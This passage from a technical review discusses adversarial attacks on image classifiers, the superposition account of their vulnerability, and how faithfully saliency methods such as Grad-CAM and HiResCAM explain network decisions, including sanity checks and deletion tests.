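More recent work looks for the cause in how networks store features. A layer with a few hundred neurons may represent thousands of features, each as a direction in the space of neuron activations. That many directions can't all be at right angles to each other, so activating one feature also slightly activates others. Researchers call this arrangement superposition.

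If feature $i$ has direction $v_i$ (a vector of length 1) and activation $a_i$, the layer's output is $h=\sum_i a_i v_i$. Reading off feature $j$ gives

$$v_j^\top h=a_j+\sum_{i\ne j}a_i\,(v_j^\top v_i)$$

The sum is interference from the other features. It usually stays small because an ordinary image activates few features at once. But if 100 features each have an overlap of 0.1 with "airliner", and an attack activates each of them by 0.05, the reading for "airliner" rises by 0.5, even though each feature adds only 0.005.

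In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) tested this mechanism in small artificial networks that had to represent more classes than they had dimensions. They calculated the best possible attack from the arrangement of the class directions. The perturbations that PGD found pointed in nearly the same direction as this attack, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. When they gave the network as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example.

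The arrangement of features also affected how often attacks transferred between networks. Networks trained on uncorrelated inputs arranged their features differently, and attacks transferred between them only 5% of the time. Strongly correlated inputs made the networks arrange their features in nearly the same way, and transfer rose to 98%.

The evidence from real images is more mixed. Stevinson and colleagues mostly used vision transformers rather than convolutional networks, and passed each network's final representation through a narrow layer. When this layer had two dimensions for the ten CIFAR-10 classes, interference predicted the attacks' side effects on other classes well, with a correlation of 0.89. For example, one attack that changed the prediction from "truck" to "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". When the layer had ten dimensions, the correlation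 was only 0.16. They conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable but is not necessary.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on ResNet18, a convolutional network. Sparse autoencoders describe a layer's activations as combinations of a few features from a large learned set. For the same number of active features, these descriptions were more accurate for adversarially trained networks, which suggests that those networks have less superposition. This evidence is indirect because Gorton and Lewis could not change the amount of superposition in ResNet18 and see whether its robustness changed.

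Ilyas and colleagues treat fragility as a property of patterns in the images. Under the interference account, the same pattern can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on which features overlap with it. Under either account, an attack can succeed without moving importance to another part of the image.

### Gradient maps after adversarial training

If ordinary networks rely on fragile patterns, adversarial training should change their saliency maps, and it does change their gradient maps. Zhang and Zhu found that the maps of adversarially trained networks were sparser and followed the outlines of objects. The maps still followed these outlines when the researchers replaced the textures by style transfer or pushed pixel values towards black and white. The ordinary networks' maps were noisier and followed the outlines less closely.

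Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019) measured this resemblance between image and map. Mangla, Singh and Balasubramanian (2020), in *On Saliency Maps and Adversarial Robustness*, describe their main result, which is that alignment and robustness rise together in a linear classifier. If the sign of $w^\top x$ decides the class, the smallest change that flips it has length

$$\frac{|w^\top x|}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

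The gradient map of this classifier is $w$, so the same expression measures how far the image extends in the direction of that map. For $w=(3,4)$, the image $(2,1)$ gives a value of 10/5 = 2, while $(2,-1)$ gives 2/5 = 0.4. The second image is less aligned with the map, and an attacker needs only a fifth as much change to flip its class.

For a network, the derivation assumes that the class scores are roughly linear near the image. A small change $e$ then alters the score of class $j$ by about $e^\top\nabla S_j(x)$. To switch the prediction from class $c$ to class $j$, the change must satisfy

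$$e^\top\big(\nabla S_j(x)-\nabla S_c(x)\big)>S_c(x)-S_j(x)$$

The smallest change to an image that switches the network's prediction from one class to another points along the difference between the two classes' gradient maps. Gradient maps therefore contain information about how to attack the network, at least where the linear approximation holds. But for networks, Etmann and colleagues could establish only a loose bound relating robustness to the alignment between an image and its gradient map.

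Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) explain in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* why the maps become sparse. In Goodfellow and colleagues' linear model, an attack can shift the score by up to ε times the sum of the absolute weights. The weights (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) have the same length, but with ε = 0.1 an attack can shift the score by up to 0.10 for the first and 0.14 for the second. Training against such attacks therefore favours gradients with many values at or near zero.

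Lunk and colleagues prove a version of this for two-layer networks trained with a method close to standard adversarial training. In their experiments on larger networks, ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet50 on ImageNet, stronger adversarial training also made the gradients sparser. By their explanation, training should not favour the sparse weights when the attack is limited by the total length of the perturbation instead of the change to each pixel, because the two sets of weights above are then equally vulnerable. Training against such attacks did not increase sparsity in their experiments.

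Bhusal and colleagues combined adversarial training with feature-map smoothing. After an early block of the network, they blur each feature map, let the network learn how to mix the blurred channels, and add the result to the original maps. On Fashion-MNIST, adversarial training raised the Gini index, which measures how concentrated the importance is, from 0.54 to 0.74, or to 0.73 with smoothing. Smoothing reversed about two thirds of the loss in relative output stability on Fashion-MNIST, but almost none on CIFAR-10.

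### A changed network or a better explanation

The saliency method stayed the same in these experiments, so the cleaner maps came from changes in the network. Zhang and Zhu showed one such change without using saliency maps, finding that adversarial training made networks less dependent on texture. They took test images that each network had classified correctly, replaced the textures by style transfer, and measured accuracy again. On Tiny ImageNet, the ordinary network recognised 7.25% of the altered images, while adversarially trained networks recognised between 15% and 21%. An ordinary network deliberately undertrained to bring its clean accuracy closer to that of the robust networks recognised 7.16%.

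The noisy map of an ordinary network may be just as faithful as the clean map of a robust one. If the ordinary network relies on fine patterns that look like noise to people, a faithful map should look noisy. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that nobody can expect explanations to be both faithful and meaningful to people while networks depend on such patterns. Methods that tidy the map without changing the network may hide what the network uses.

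Bhusal and colleagues report measurements consistent with this. They tested faithfulness by removing the pixels the map ranked highest and recording how much accuracy fell. On Fashion-MNIST, the faithfulness score of plain gradient maps went from 0.22 to 0.21 after adversarial training, although the maps had become much sparser. On CIFAR-10, the score rose slightly, from 0.20 to 0.23.

People nevertheless preferred the cleaner maps. Bhusal and colleagues showed gradient maps from both datasets to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision. On a five-point scale, the students' average trust in the classification was 2.02 for the ordinary networks, 3.08 after adversarial training and 3.14 with smoothing added. The ordinary networks were the most accurate on clean images, at 90.9% on CIFAR-10 against 80.8% for adversarial training with smoothing. The students couldn't have known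 this from the maps, which is a good reason not to treat a map's appearance as evidence of the network's accuracy.

For the same reason, a hospital couldn't use an adversarially trained copy of its network to explain the original's mistakes. The copy's maps might be easier to read, but they would describe a network that behaves differently.

### No clear improvement for Grad-CAM

The improvement in gradient maps does not seem to extend to Grad-CAM. In *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?*, Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues (2022) compared ordinary and adversarially trained versions of five architectures. For each architecture, they checked whether the maps highlighted the object in 2,000 ImageNet photographs that both versions classified correctly.

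Nourelahi and colleagues found that adversarial training significantly improved the gradient-based maps on both of their location tests. It made no significant difference to Grad-CAM or its predecessor CAM, whose maps looked similar for ordinary and adversarially trained (robust) networks on most images. They also ran two tests that change pixels and track the network's confidence. The ordinary networks did better on one and the robust networks on the other, largely because the robust networks were less confident overall.

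This result is a problem for explaining attacks with Grad-CAM. The ordinary ResNet50 classified 0.35% of attacked images correctly and the robust one 36.11%, so the two networks must rely on different things. Yet their Grad-CAM maps highlighted the object about equally well. Both networks probably use the dog, but different features of it, and Grad-CAM's grid is too coarse to show the difference. However, the comparison used clean images, so the two networks' maps might still shift differently under attack.

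### Comparing channels under attack

A global explanation can compare channels instead of heatmaps. In a network that ends with average pooling and one linear layer, each cell of each feature map contributes to the class score in proportion to its activation times its channel's weight. Summing these contributions over channels gives the Grad-CAM heatmap, apart from the final ReLU and rescaling, and summing them over positions gives one number per channel. The heatmap therefore doesn't distinguish fur from the faint pattern, and the channel totals don't show where either one is.

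*CIFS* (2021) compares ResNet18's channel activations on clean and attacked CIFAR-10 images. It averages each of the last layer's 512 feature maps to a single number, then averages these numbers over all test images of a class. It sorts the channels by their weight for that class and plots the results for clean and attacked images. It also records how often each channel is active, meaning that its value exceeds 1% of the maximum.

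*Towards Adversarial Robustness of Deep Vision Algorithms* (2022) uses this comparison to describe the network's behaviour under attack. Clean images strongly activate the channels that support the correct class. Attacked images tend to activate low-ranked channels, which contribute little to that class or count against it. Adversarial training strengthens the supporting channels on attacked images and suppresses the others, but around 150 low-ranked channels remained much more active on attacked images than on clean ones.

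This account is more specific than MOD's because it identifies which channels an attack changes and whether they support the correct class. But most people could not use a channel number as an explanation, and superposition makes it harder to name each channel.

Gorton and Lewis count the features that their sparse autoencoders detect rather than analysing single channels. Across 100,000 images per condition, the last stage of ResNet18 had an average of 126 active features on clean images and 351 under PGD. FGSM barely changed this average (128), but it raised the count in the first layer from 36 to 46. The increase under PGD fits the idea that attacks combine many small interfering features. It could also arise because the autoencoder needs more features to describe activations unlike those it was trained on.

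Other comparisons start from a single image. *NeuralDivergence* (2019), a visualisation tool, plots an attacked image's neuron activations against the distribution for each class. In its example, changing one pixel makes a network classify a cat as a dog, but the image's activations are still unlike those of most dogs. Comparing only the clean and attacked cat would not have shown this.

### What location can still reveal

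Researchers who use heatmaps can argue that a change in location is a useful sign that something has gone wrong, even if it doesn't explain the attack. Renkhoff and colleagues found larger heatmap changes under attack than under random noise, and Wu and colleagues found that heatmaps moved further when an attack succeeded. An engineer could use these signs to select images for closer inspection without knowing which features had changed.

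Features and locations can also change together. *Explainable Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks Using Activation Profiles* (2021) compares a clean handwritten digit with its attacked copy. Four units in one layer changed as expected from the average difference between the digits 0 and 9. Several other units changed strongly but seemed to have no effect on the prediction. The layer's strongest activations were at the lower left for the clean digit and mostly at the centre right for the attacked one. A heatmap might have picked up this shift, but it would not have separated the four relevant units from the rest.

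Mangla and colleagues provide a different kind of evidence that location is useful. They observed that in the later stages of adversarial training, the perturbations increasingly fell on the parts of the image that distinguish its class. They then made networks more robust by using boxes or outlines around the objects as rough saliency maps to generate perturbations for training. Knowing where the object is can therefore help defend a network, even if it doesn't identify the features that an attack exploits.

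However, the location that a heatmap highlights is an unreliable sign of an attack. Many of the DeepFool attacks in Lorenz and colleagues' experiments changed the prediction but barely changed the heatmap. For those images, researchers could check whether the channel contributions had changed. Concept relevance propagation could then show where each changed channel responded.

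## Whether Grad-CAM shows what the network used

In some networks, Grad-CAM may highlight places that did not influence the score. It gives each channel a single weight for the whole image, so if a network uses a feature at the top of the image but not at the bottom, the heatmap can highlight both places. Researchers who average, group or compare Grad-CAM heatmaps usually assume that the highlighted places influenced the score.

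### One weight per channel

Suppose a network has a single channel, with this feature map $A$ and these derivatives $G$ of the class score:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad G=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The feature is present at the top left and the bottom right, but only the top-left cell affects the score. Grad-CAM averages the four derivatives to get a channel weight of 1, then multiplies the whole feature map by that weight. This leaves $A$ unchanged, with both corners equally bright.

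Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, proposed a simple repair. Their method, HiResCAM, skips the averaging and multiplies each cell by its own derivative before adding up the channels:

$$H^c=\sum_k \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k}\odot A^k$$

The symbol ⊙ stands for multiplication cell by cell. In the toy network this gives 4 at the top left and 0 everywhere else.

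Averaging can also hide evidence. Suppose the derivative is 1 at the two cells where the feature is present and −3 at the two where it is absent. Both cells with the feature raise the score, and HiResCAM marks them both. But the mean derivative is −1, so Grad-CAM gives both cells negative values, which it then sets to zero.

Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM is exact at the last convolutional layer of any network that ends in one fully connected layer. Such a network multiplies every cell by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

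$$y^c=\sum_k\sum_{i,j}w^{c,k}_{ij}A^k_{ij}+b^c$$

The derivative at each cell is its weight, so HiResCAM shows the terms that the network adds up. Before rescaling, these terms sum to the class score minus the constant $b^c$. If several fully connected layers follow the last convolutional layer, neither method has this guarantee.

### Networks that avoid the problem

Many popular networks, including ResNet, GoogLeNet and DenseNet, average each feature map to a single number before the final layer. Every cell of a feature map then has the same derivative, so averaging the derivatives in Grad-CAM loses no information. For these networks, Grad-CAM produces the same heatmaps at the last convolutional layer as HiResCAM and CAM, the older method that Grad-CAM generalises.

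VGG16 is different because it passes the individual cells to fully connected layers. Heatmaps from earlier layers can also be wrong in any of these networks, since the derivatives there usually vary from cell to cell.

The problem therefore affects some of the earlier studies more than others. Engelmann and colleagues used a ResNet18, so the problem doesn't affect their retinal heatmaps if they come from the last convolutional layer. Renkhoff and colleagues compared heatmaps from every convolutional layer of VGG16, and the problem can occur in all of them.

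Chakraborty and colleagues compared VGG16 with four networks that, unlike VGG16, normally average their feature maps. Because Grad-CAM averages the derivatives across each feature map, it could have made VGG16 look more stable than it was. Suppose an attack moves the derivative of 4 in the toy example from the top left to the bottom right. The network now uses the opposite corner, but the mean derivative is still 1, so the Grad-CAM heatmap doesn't change and NISSIM is 0. Repeating the measurement with HiResCAM would give some idea of how often this happens, although HiResCAM isn't guaranteed to show what VGG16 used either.

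### Larger and smoother heatmaps

Draelos and Carin tested Grad-CAM on versions of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 that end in one fully connected layer, without averaging the feature maps first. They trained both networks on PASCAL VOC 2012 and compared each heatmap with the contributions that the network had added up. Grad-CAM's average distance from these contributions ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for aeroplanes, and both extremes were in the ResNet. HiResCAM's distance was always 0 because it computes the same contributions, so this result is not independent evidence in its favour.

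They also showed crowd workers pairs of heatmaps for 250 combinations of image and class, without naming the methods. For most classes, the workers found Grad-CAM's highlights bigger, smoother and more focused on the object. Grad-CAM also matched the outlines of objects slightly better. For the ResNet, its average overlap was 31.8%, against 29.1% for the other method.

So the less accurate heatmap often looked better, which can be misleading in medicine. In examples from chest CT scans, Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and body wall for lung abnormalities, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs.

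### A network that can't see the bottom of the image

A network that provably ignores part of its input offers a more direct test. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, began with a theorem about a small untrained network with one convolutional layer, a pooling step that keeps the highest value in each small block, and one linear layer. They set the weights for the lower half of the feature maps to zero, so that half couldn't affect the score, and drew all the other weights at random.

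They proved that if the network has more than 20 filters, the expected Grad-CAM value (the average over all random draws of the weights) is positive wherever the image isn't completely black, even in the lower half. A channel's weight in this network is as likely to be negative as positive, so at any one position, about half of the random networks produce a negative sum and the rest produce a positive one. ReLU turns the negative sums into zero, so the average is positive.

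The theorem shows that nothing in Grad-CAM prevents it from highlighting the unused half. But the theorem covers only untrained networks, so Taimeskhanov and colleagues also trained a version of VGG16 on ImageNet. They permanently set the weights for the bottom nine of the 14 rows in its last feature maps to zero. The remaining five rows still respond to a large part of the image, because each cell draws on pixels well beyond its own patch, so only the bottom 24% of the image has no influence. The network classified 66.5% of the validation images correctly, compared with 71.5% for the same network without the restriction.

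They tested it on two sets of 100 images. Each image has one animal near the top and another of the same class in the unseen strip. They made the first set by splicing photographs together and the second with an image generator.

For each heatmap, they divided the norm (the square root of the sum of the squared values) of the unseen strip by the norm of the whole map. Grad-CAM scored 22.7% on the spliced images and 21.6% on the generated ones. A heatmap with the same value everywhere would score 49%, the square root of 0.24, because the strip covers 24% of the map, so these scores are not shares of the total importance. At 22.7%, the strip is a little under half as intense as the heatmap overall, which is still quite visible for an area that the network can't use.

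Six related methods scored between 18.5% and 55.8%. Two of them, Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM, calculate their channel weights without gradients, by hiding parts of the image or removing feature maps. This suggests that the problem is using one weight per channel, however a method calculates it.

HiResCAM scored 0% on both sets, but it made a different error. Its heatmaps were blank over the bottom 61% of the image, although only the bottom 24% had no influence on the score. The 37% in between could still affect the score through the cells above it. HiResCAM can therefore be exact about the cells of the last feature map and still be wrong about the pixels. The same applies to Grad-CAM in a ResNet, where each cell also depends on a large area of the image.

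The experiment does not measure how wrong Grad-CAM is for an ordinary VGG16, which has no such barrier. The images also made the error likely, because the second animal activated the same channels as the first.

*Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022) uses a similar design, called DiFull, which arranges several images in a grid and disconnects each class score from all but one of them. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) applies this test to Grad-CAM and other methods on VGG19 and ResNet152, and finds that some methods highlight images that could not have affected the score.

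### Explaining the score or the probability

A second problem affects ResNets too. A heatmap for one class explains that class's score, but the class's probability also depends on the other classes' scores. If every score rises by 5, softmax returns the same probabilities.

Setpal and Liu (2026), in *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*, show what this means for HiResCAM. If we add any matrix $M$ to the heatmaps of all the classes, the new heatmaps correspond to exactly the same probabilities. Suppose a network has these heatmaps for "dog" and "cat":

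$$H^{\text{dog}}=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad H^{\text{cat}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}$$

The scores are 4 and 3, so the probability of "dog" is 73%. If we add 5 to the bottom-right cell of both heatmaps, the scores become 9 and 8 and the probability is still 73%. But the heatmap for "dog" now peaks at the bottom right, where the evidence favours "cat".

A small change to the network can cause such a shift. In a ResNet, we could add the same amount to one channel's weight for every class. An image's class scores would all change by the same amount, so no prediction would change, but the channel would count for more in every heatmap. This also applies to Grad-CAM, which coincides with CAM in a ResNet.

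A network with fixed weights still has only one heatmap for each image and class. The theorem shows that part of this heatmap may be unrelated to the predicted probabilities. It also shows that two networks with identical predictions can have different heatmaps, which is a problem when comparing networks.

To remove the ambiguity, Setpal and Liu subtract one class's heatmap from the other's, which they call ContrastiveCAM:

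$$C^{(c,c')}=H^c-H^{c'}$$

For "dog" against "cat", this gives 3 at the top left and −2 at the bottom right, both before and after the shift. The values add up to 1, the difference between the two scores, and these differences determine the probability of the class:

$$p_c=\frac{1}{\sum_{c'}\exp\big(-\sum_{i,j}C^{(c,c')}_{ij}\big)}$$

With many classes, there is one such heatmap for each rival class. You can also average them into one by subtracting the mean heatmap of all the classes from the chosen class's heatmap. A network with a single output for a yes-or-no question doesn't need this correction, because its score already compares the two answers.

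*DiffGradCAM* presented a similar idea earlier. It subtracts a summary of the rival classes' scores, such as their mean, from the target score and then applies Grad-CAM to the difference. It still averages the derivatives, so it does not solve the problem with VGG16. But it does address another weakness, which is that an ordinary heatmap for the correct class can miss an attack that works mainly by raising a rival class's score.

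Setpal and Liu also used their heatmaps in training, penalising a ResNet-50 for evidence outside the object. Accuracy on photographs of birds in unfamiliar surroundings rose from 41.7% to 73.3%, which is good evidence that the heatmaps captured something the network was using. The result doesn't favour the contrastive version in particular, because that version coincides with HiResCAM on this two-class task. On ImageNet photographs with replaced backgrounds, where the two methods differ, accuracy rose only from 74.8% to 75.8%.

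### The impossibility theorems

A more general objection comes from Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. They ask whether an attribution score can reveal what would happen to the output if one feature changed by a moderate amount. Their main theorem concerns methods with two properties:

- Completeness, as before, means that the scores add up to the output, but here minus the average output for some baseline, such as a black image.
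- Linearity means that if the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then a feature's score depends only on its own function.

Two popular methods, SHAP and integrated gradients, have both properties. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no test based on such scores is guaranteed to do better than guessing between two possible behaviours of the network near the input. For any such test,

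$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

Here sensitivity is the worst-case probability of detecting a behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the worst-case probability of ruling it out when it is absent. Guessing by coin flip gives 0.5 for both, which already reaches this limit.

Suppose a network has one input, with a value of 1 and a baseline of 0. Completeness requires the attribution to equal the output at 1 minus the output at 0. Consider three networks that output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so that each has an attribution of 1. The first network's output rises steadily and is still rising when the input reaches 1, so a small increase in the input would raise it. The second network's output reaches 1 early and stays there, so the same increase would leave it unchanged. The third network's output climbs to 2 at an input of 0.8 and is falling when the input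 reaches 1, so the increase would lower it.

The theorem assumes that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood of interest, and that the class of possible networks is flexible enough to behave in any given way near the input and vary freely elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the second assumption, but linear models don't.

The theorem does not directly cover Grad-CAM, which has no baseline and whose values don't generally add up to the output. HiResCAM comes closer because, in a network with one fully connected layer, its values add up to the change in the score from a baseline where all the feature maps are zero. But the step from the last feature maps to the score is linear, so the theorem's second assumption fails and HiResCAM's guarantee doesn't contradict the theorem. The guarantee covers only that step, and the path from the pixels to the last feature maps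 is as flexible as the theorem requires.

The theorem also doesn't apply to plain gradients, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that these reliably detect whether a sufficiently small change matters. But when they used attributions to predict the effect of changing single pixels by up to a tenth of their range on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, every method they tried, including plain gradients, performed close to chance. They didn't test Grad-CAM, and a single-pixel test would suit it poorly because it scores whole patches.

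*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a related result for much simpler functions, showing that a single group of correlated features is enough to make attributions to individual features fail. It also proves a positive result for methods that score groups of features. This is mildly encouraging for using regions instead of pixels, although Grad-CAM's cells are not groups chosen for this purpose.

### Evidence in Grad-CAM's favour

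The best evidence for Grad-CAM comes from comparing it with occlusion, which covers one patch of the image at a time and records how much the class score changes. Patches that change the score a lot when covered should also be bright in the Grad-CAM heatmap. Selvaraju and colleagues measured the rank correlation between the two methods on 2,510 PASCAL VOC images. A correlation of 1 would mean that both methods ranked the patches in the same order, and 0 would mean that their rankings were unrelated.

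| Method | Rank correlation with occlusion |
|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.254 |
| c-MWP | 0.220 |
| CAM | 0.208 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.168 |

The other two methods in the table also pass information backwards through the network. Guided backpropagation is a modified gradient map, and c-MWP traces which neurons contribute most to a class. Grad-CAM agreed with occlusion better than the other methods did, but the correlation was still weak, at 0.254.

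CAM is exact about the last feature maps of the networks it can explain, yet it agreed with occlusion less well than Grad-CAM did. The comparison isn't quite fair, because CAM needs a network that averages its feature maps, which the standard VGG16 doesn't do. But it suggests that even an exact account of the last feature maps may be a poor guide to how changing the image affects the output.

Grad-CAM has also had practical successes, such as exposing the gender bias in the doctor and nurse experiment. That network was a VGG16, a design for which Grad-CAM isn't guaranteed to show what the network used, but revealing the bias didn't require exact heatmaps. Grad-CAM's heatmaps also change, as they should, when researchers randomise a network's weights.

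Grad-CAM's success at finding objects is weaker evidence that it shows what the network used. Selvaraju and colleagues tested whether the heatmap's brightest point fell on the right object and whether the method rejected absent objects. Grad-CAM succeeded in 70.58% of cases and c-MWP in 60.30%. But Draelos and Carin point out that a network may recognise trains by their tracks, and a faithful heatmap should then highlight the tracks. Grad-CAM's tendency to spread over the whole object could even help it in such tests.

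### Testing a particular network

If the network averages its feature maps before the classifier, Grad-CAM does not have the channel-weight problem at the last convolutional layer. Otherwise, comparing Grad-CAM with HiResCAM on a sample of images will show how much Grad-CAM's averaging of gradients matters. In either case, a heatmap meant to explain the prediction should compare the target class with competing classes.

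None of this shows that the highlighted pixels matter, so the next step is to change them. Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) give a suitable rule in *Explaining AI-Image Detection*. Deleting the highlighted region must change the score more than deleting a region chosen without using the network. They used random noise, a blob in the centre and the edges in the image as controls. The advantage over the best control must also be unlikely to be due to chance.

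They applied this kind of test to a detector of AI-generated photographs, comparing 17 types of heatmap with random ones. Twelve beat the random heatmaps on photographs partly edited with AI, and eight did on fully generated ones. None of the Grad-CAM variants beat the random heatmaps on either set. This result may not apply to convolutional networks, because the detector used a vision transformer.

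The outcome also depended on the detector. An earlier version classified 96 of 100 edited photographs as real, and none of its heatmaps did measurably better than a random one. The test therefore has to be repeated for each network, and separately for clean and attacked images. Kuturin and colleagues consider passing the test necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation.

For a specific question, querying the network directly may be better than using a heatmap. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that enough queries will reveal whether a feature matters if there is a known limit on how fast the output can change. In their example, about 20,000 queries can detect reliance on a ten-pixel watermark more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. A researcher who can add the watermark to real photographs or remove it may need far fewer, as Lapuschkin and colleagues showed with the tag on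 the horse pictures.

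## How faithfulness is tested

Editing a watermark out of a photograph can test whether a particular network relies on that watermark. Judging a saliency method in general is harder because nobody knows the correct heatmap for an ordinary network and photograph. Researchers have tested these methods by scrambling the network, deleting parts of the image, building tasks with a known answer, and asking people to use the heatmaps.

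### Scrambling the weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) starts from the minimal requirement that a heatmap that explains a network should change when the network changes. An edge detector doesn't meet this requirement, because it outlines a bird in a photograph without using any network, yet its output looks a lot like some published saliency maps.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" describes two tests. The first replaces the weights of a trained network's last layer with random values and recomputes the heatmap, then does the same to each earlier layer in turn until nothing the network had learned is left. The second trains a network on images with shuffled labels until it has memorised over 95% of the labels, then compares its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

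Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation failed, as did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM heatmap. The maps from these two methods hardly changed, no matter how many layers the researchers scrambled.

With integrated gradients, the outline of the bird stayed visible, but the signs of the scores changed so much that the rank correlation with the original map soon fell to zero. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) explain in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* that the outline survives because methods of this kind multiply gradients by pixel values, which copies the structure of the image into the map whatever the weights are.

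Grad-CAM passed the test, but its result looks less convincing when measured by SSIM, the score used to calculate MOD. For an Inception v3 network, the SSIM between Grad-CAM heatmaps before and after scrambling stayed about as high as for the two methods that failed. SSIM between Grad-CAM heatmaps can therefore be high even when one of the networks has lost much of what it learned, so a low MOD is weak evidence that a network still relies on the same parts of a face after an attack.

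### Objections to the scrambling test

A saliency method may correctly produce the same heatmap for a trained and an untrained network. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that an MNIST image contains only a digit. Even an untrained network may therefore respond mostly to the digit, which the correct heatmap for the trained network also highlights.

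Researchers built tasks for which two networks should produce different heatmaps. In one task, each image contained a digit and sometimes a rectangle or circle. One network learned to name the digit and another to name the added shape, both with 99% accuracy. Guided backpropagation passed this test, highlighting the digit for the first network and the shape for the second. Its original failure may have been due more to the images than to the method.

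*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) shows that the test also gives noisy maps better scores, because SSIM depends on the covariance between two maps and unrelated noise has a covariance of zero. A method that returned fresh random numbers every time would get a nearly perfect score without using the network. Plain gradient maps are noisy, so the test favours them.

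The other problem is that scrambling from the last layer downwards leaves much of the network working. If the early layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no later layer can use it, so the lake should be dark in a faithful heatmap both before and after the later layers are scrambled. ResNet's shortcuts also carry information past the scrambled layers. When Binder and colleagues scrambled single layers of a ResNet-34, the class scores were still clearly correlated with those from before the scrambling.

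The scrambling test also ranked saliency methods differently from a test that blurs parts of the image. Guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation did worse than gradient maps when Binder and colleagues scrambled the weights, but substantially better when they blurred patches of the image.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two repairs. One averages the heatmaps of 50 noisy copies of each image before comparing them, which removes much of the advantage of noisy methods. The other drops SSIM and scrambles the whole network at once. It then measures how much the heatmap's entropy $\xi$ rises:

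$$q=\frac{\xi(\hat e)-\xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

Here $e$ is the original heatmap and $\hat e$ is the heatmap after scrambling. The entropy measures how evenly a heatmap's values are spread across a set of bins. For example, a heatmap with three cells in the low bin and one in the high bin has an entropy of 0.56. If scrambling leaves two cells in each bin, the entropy rises to 0.69 and $q$ is 0.23. A higher $q$ counts as better.

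All the methods Hedström and colleagues tested changed to some degree, so all passed the basic test. The rankings changed a lot between the original test and the entropy version, which put guided backpropagation above plain gradients. In some settings, random heatmaps even ranked above Grad-CAM, though the margins were small. Hedström and colleagues also scored the tests for reliability on a scale from 0 to 1, and the original and both repaired versions scored between 0.52 and 0.74.

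The scrambling test is most useful for rejecting methods. The review *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) calls sensitivity to the weights necessary but not sufficient for a correct explanation. A heatmap can change completely when the weights change and still highlight the wrong places both before and after.

### Deletion and insertion

The deletion test removes pixels from the image, most important first, and tracks the probability of the target class. If the heatmap is faithful, the probability should fall quickly. The insertion test starts from a blank image and adds the most important pixels first, so the probability should rise quickly. The area under each probability curve summarises the result.

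Suppose the network gives "dog" a probability of 0.9, and we delete a quarter of the image at a time. With one heatmap, the probability goes from 0.9 to 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. Joining the points with straight lines gives an area of

$$0.25\left(\tfrac{0.9}{2}+0.4+0.2+0.1+\tfrac{0.1}{2}\right)=0.30$$

With a second heatmap, the probabilities are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, and the area is 0.575. The first heatmap is better, because a lower area is better for deletion. If insertion with the first heatmap gives probabilities of 0.1, 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9, its insertion area is 0.675. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) subtracts the deletion area from the insertion area to get a single score, which would be 0.375 for the first heatmap.

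The areas also depend on how confident the network is. If a second network's probabilities are exactly half of those above, its deletion area is 0.15 and its insertion area is about 0.34. Its heatmap then looks twice as good as the first network's by deletion and half as good by insertion, although the deletions change both networks' probabilities by the same proportion.

Nourelahi and colleagues found this effect in practice. Their ordinary ResNet-50 had an average confidence of 0.89, and the adversarially trained one had 0.56. Across ten networks, average confidence had a rank correlation of 0.88 with average deletion area. They advise against using either test to compare networks with different confidence levels.

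Pixel-by-pixel deletion also suits Grad-CAM poorly. Nourelahi and colleagues removed 448 pixels at a time, but each cell of a ResNet-50's final 7 × 7 grid covers a patch of 1,024 pixels. The interpolation used to enlarge the heatmap therefore determines the order in which pixels within a patch are deleted. For heatmaps of this type, *NObSP* (2026) deletes whole regions instead.

### Blanked images and retraining

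The main problem with deletion is that the network never saw half-blanked images in training. Its score may fall because the image is unfamiliar, even if the missing pixels were unimportant. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. When they blanked 90% of the pixels in each ImageNet photograph at random, a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. Networks trained on the blanked photographs reached 63.53%, so most of the information was still there, but the original network couldn't use it.

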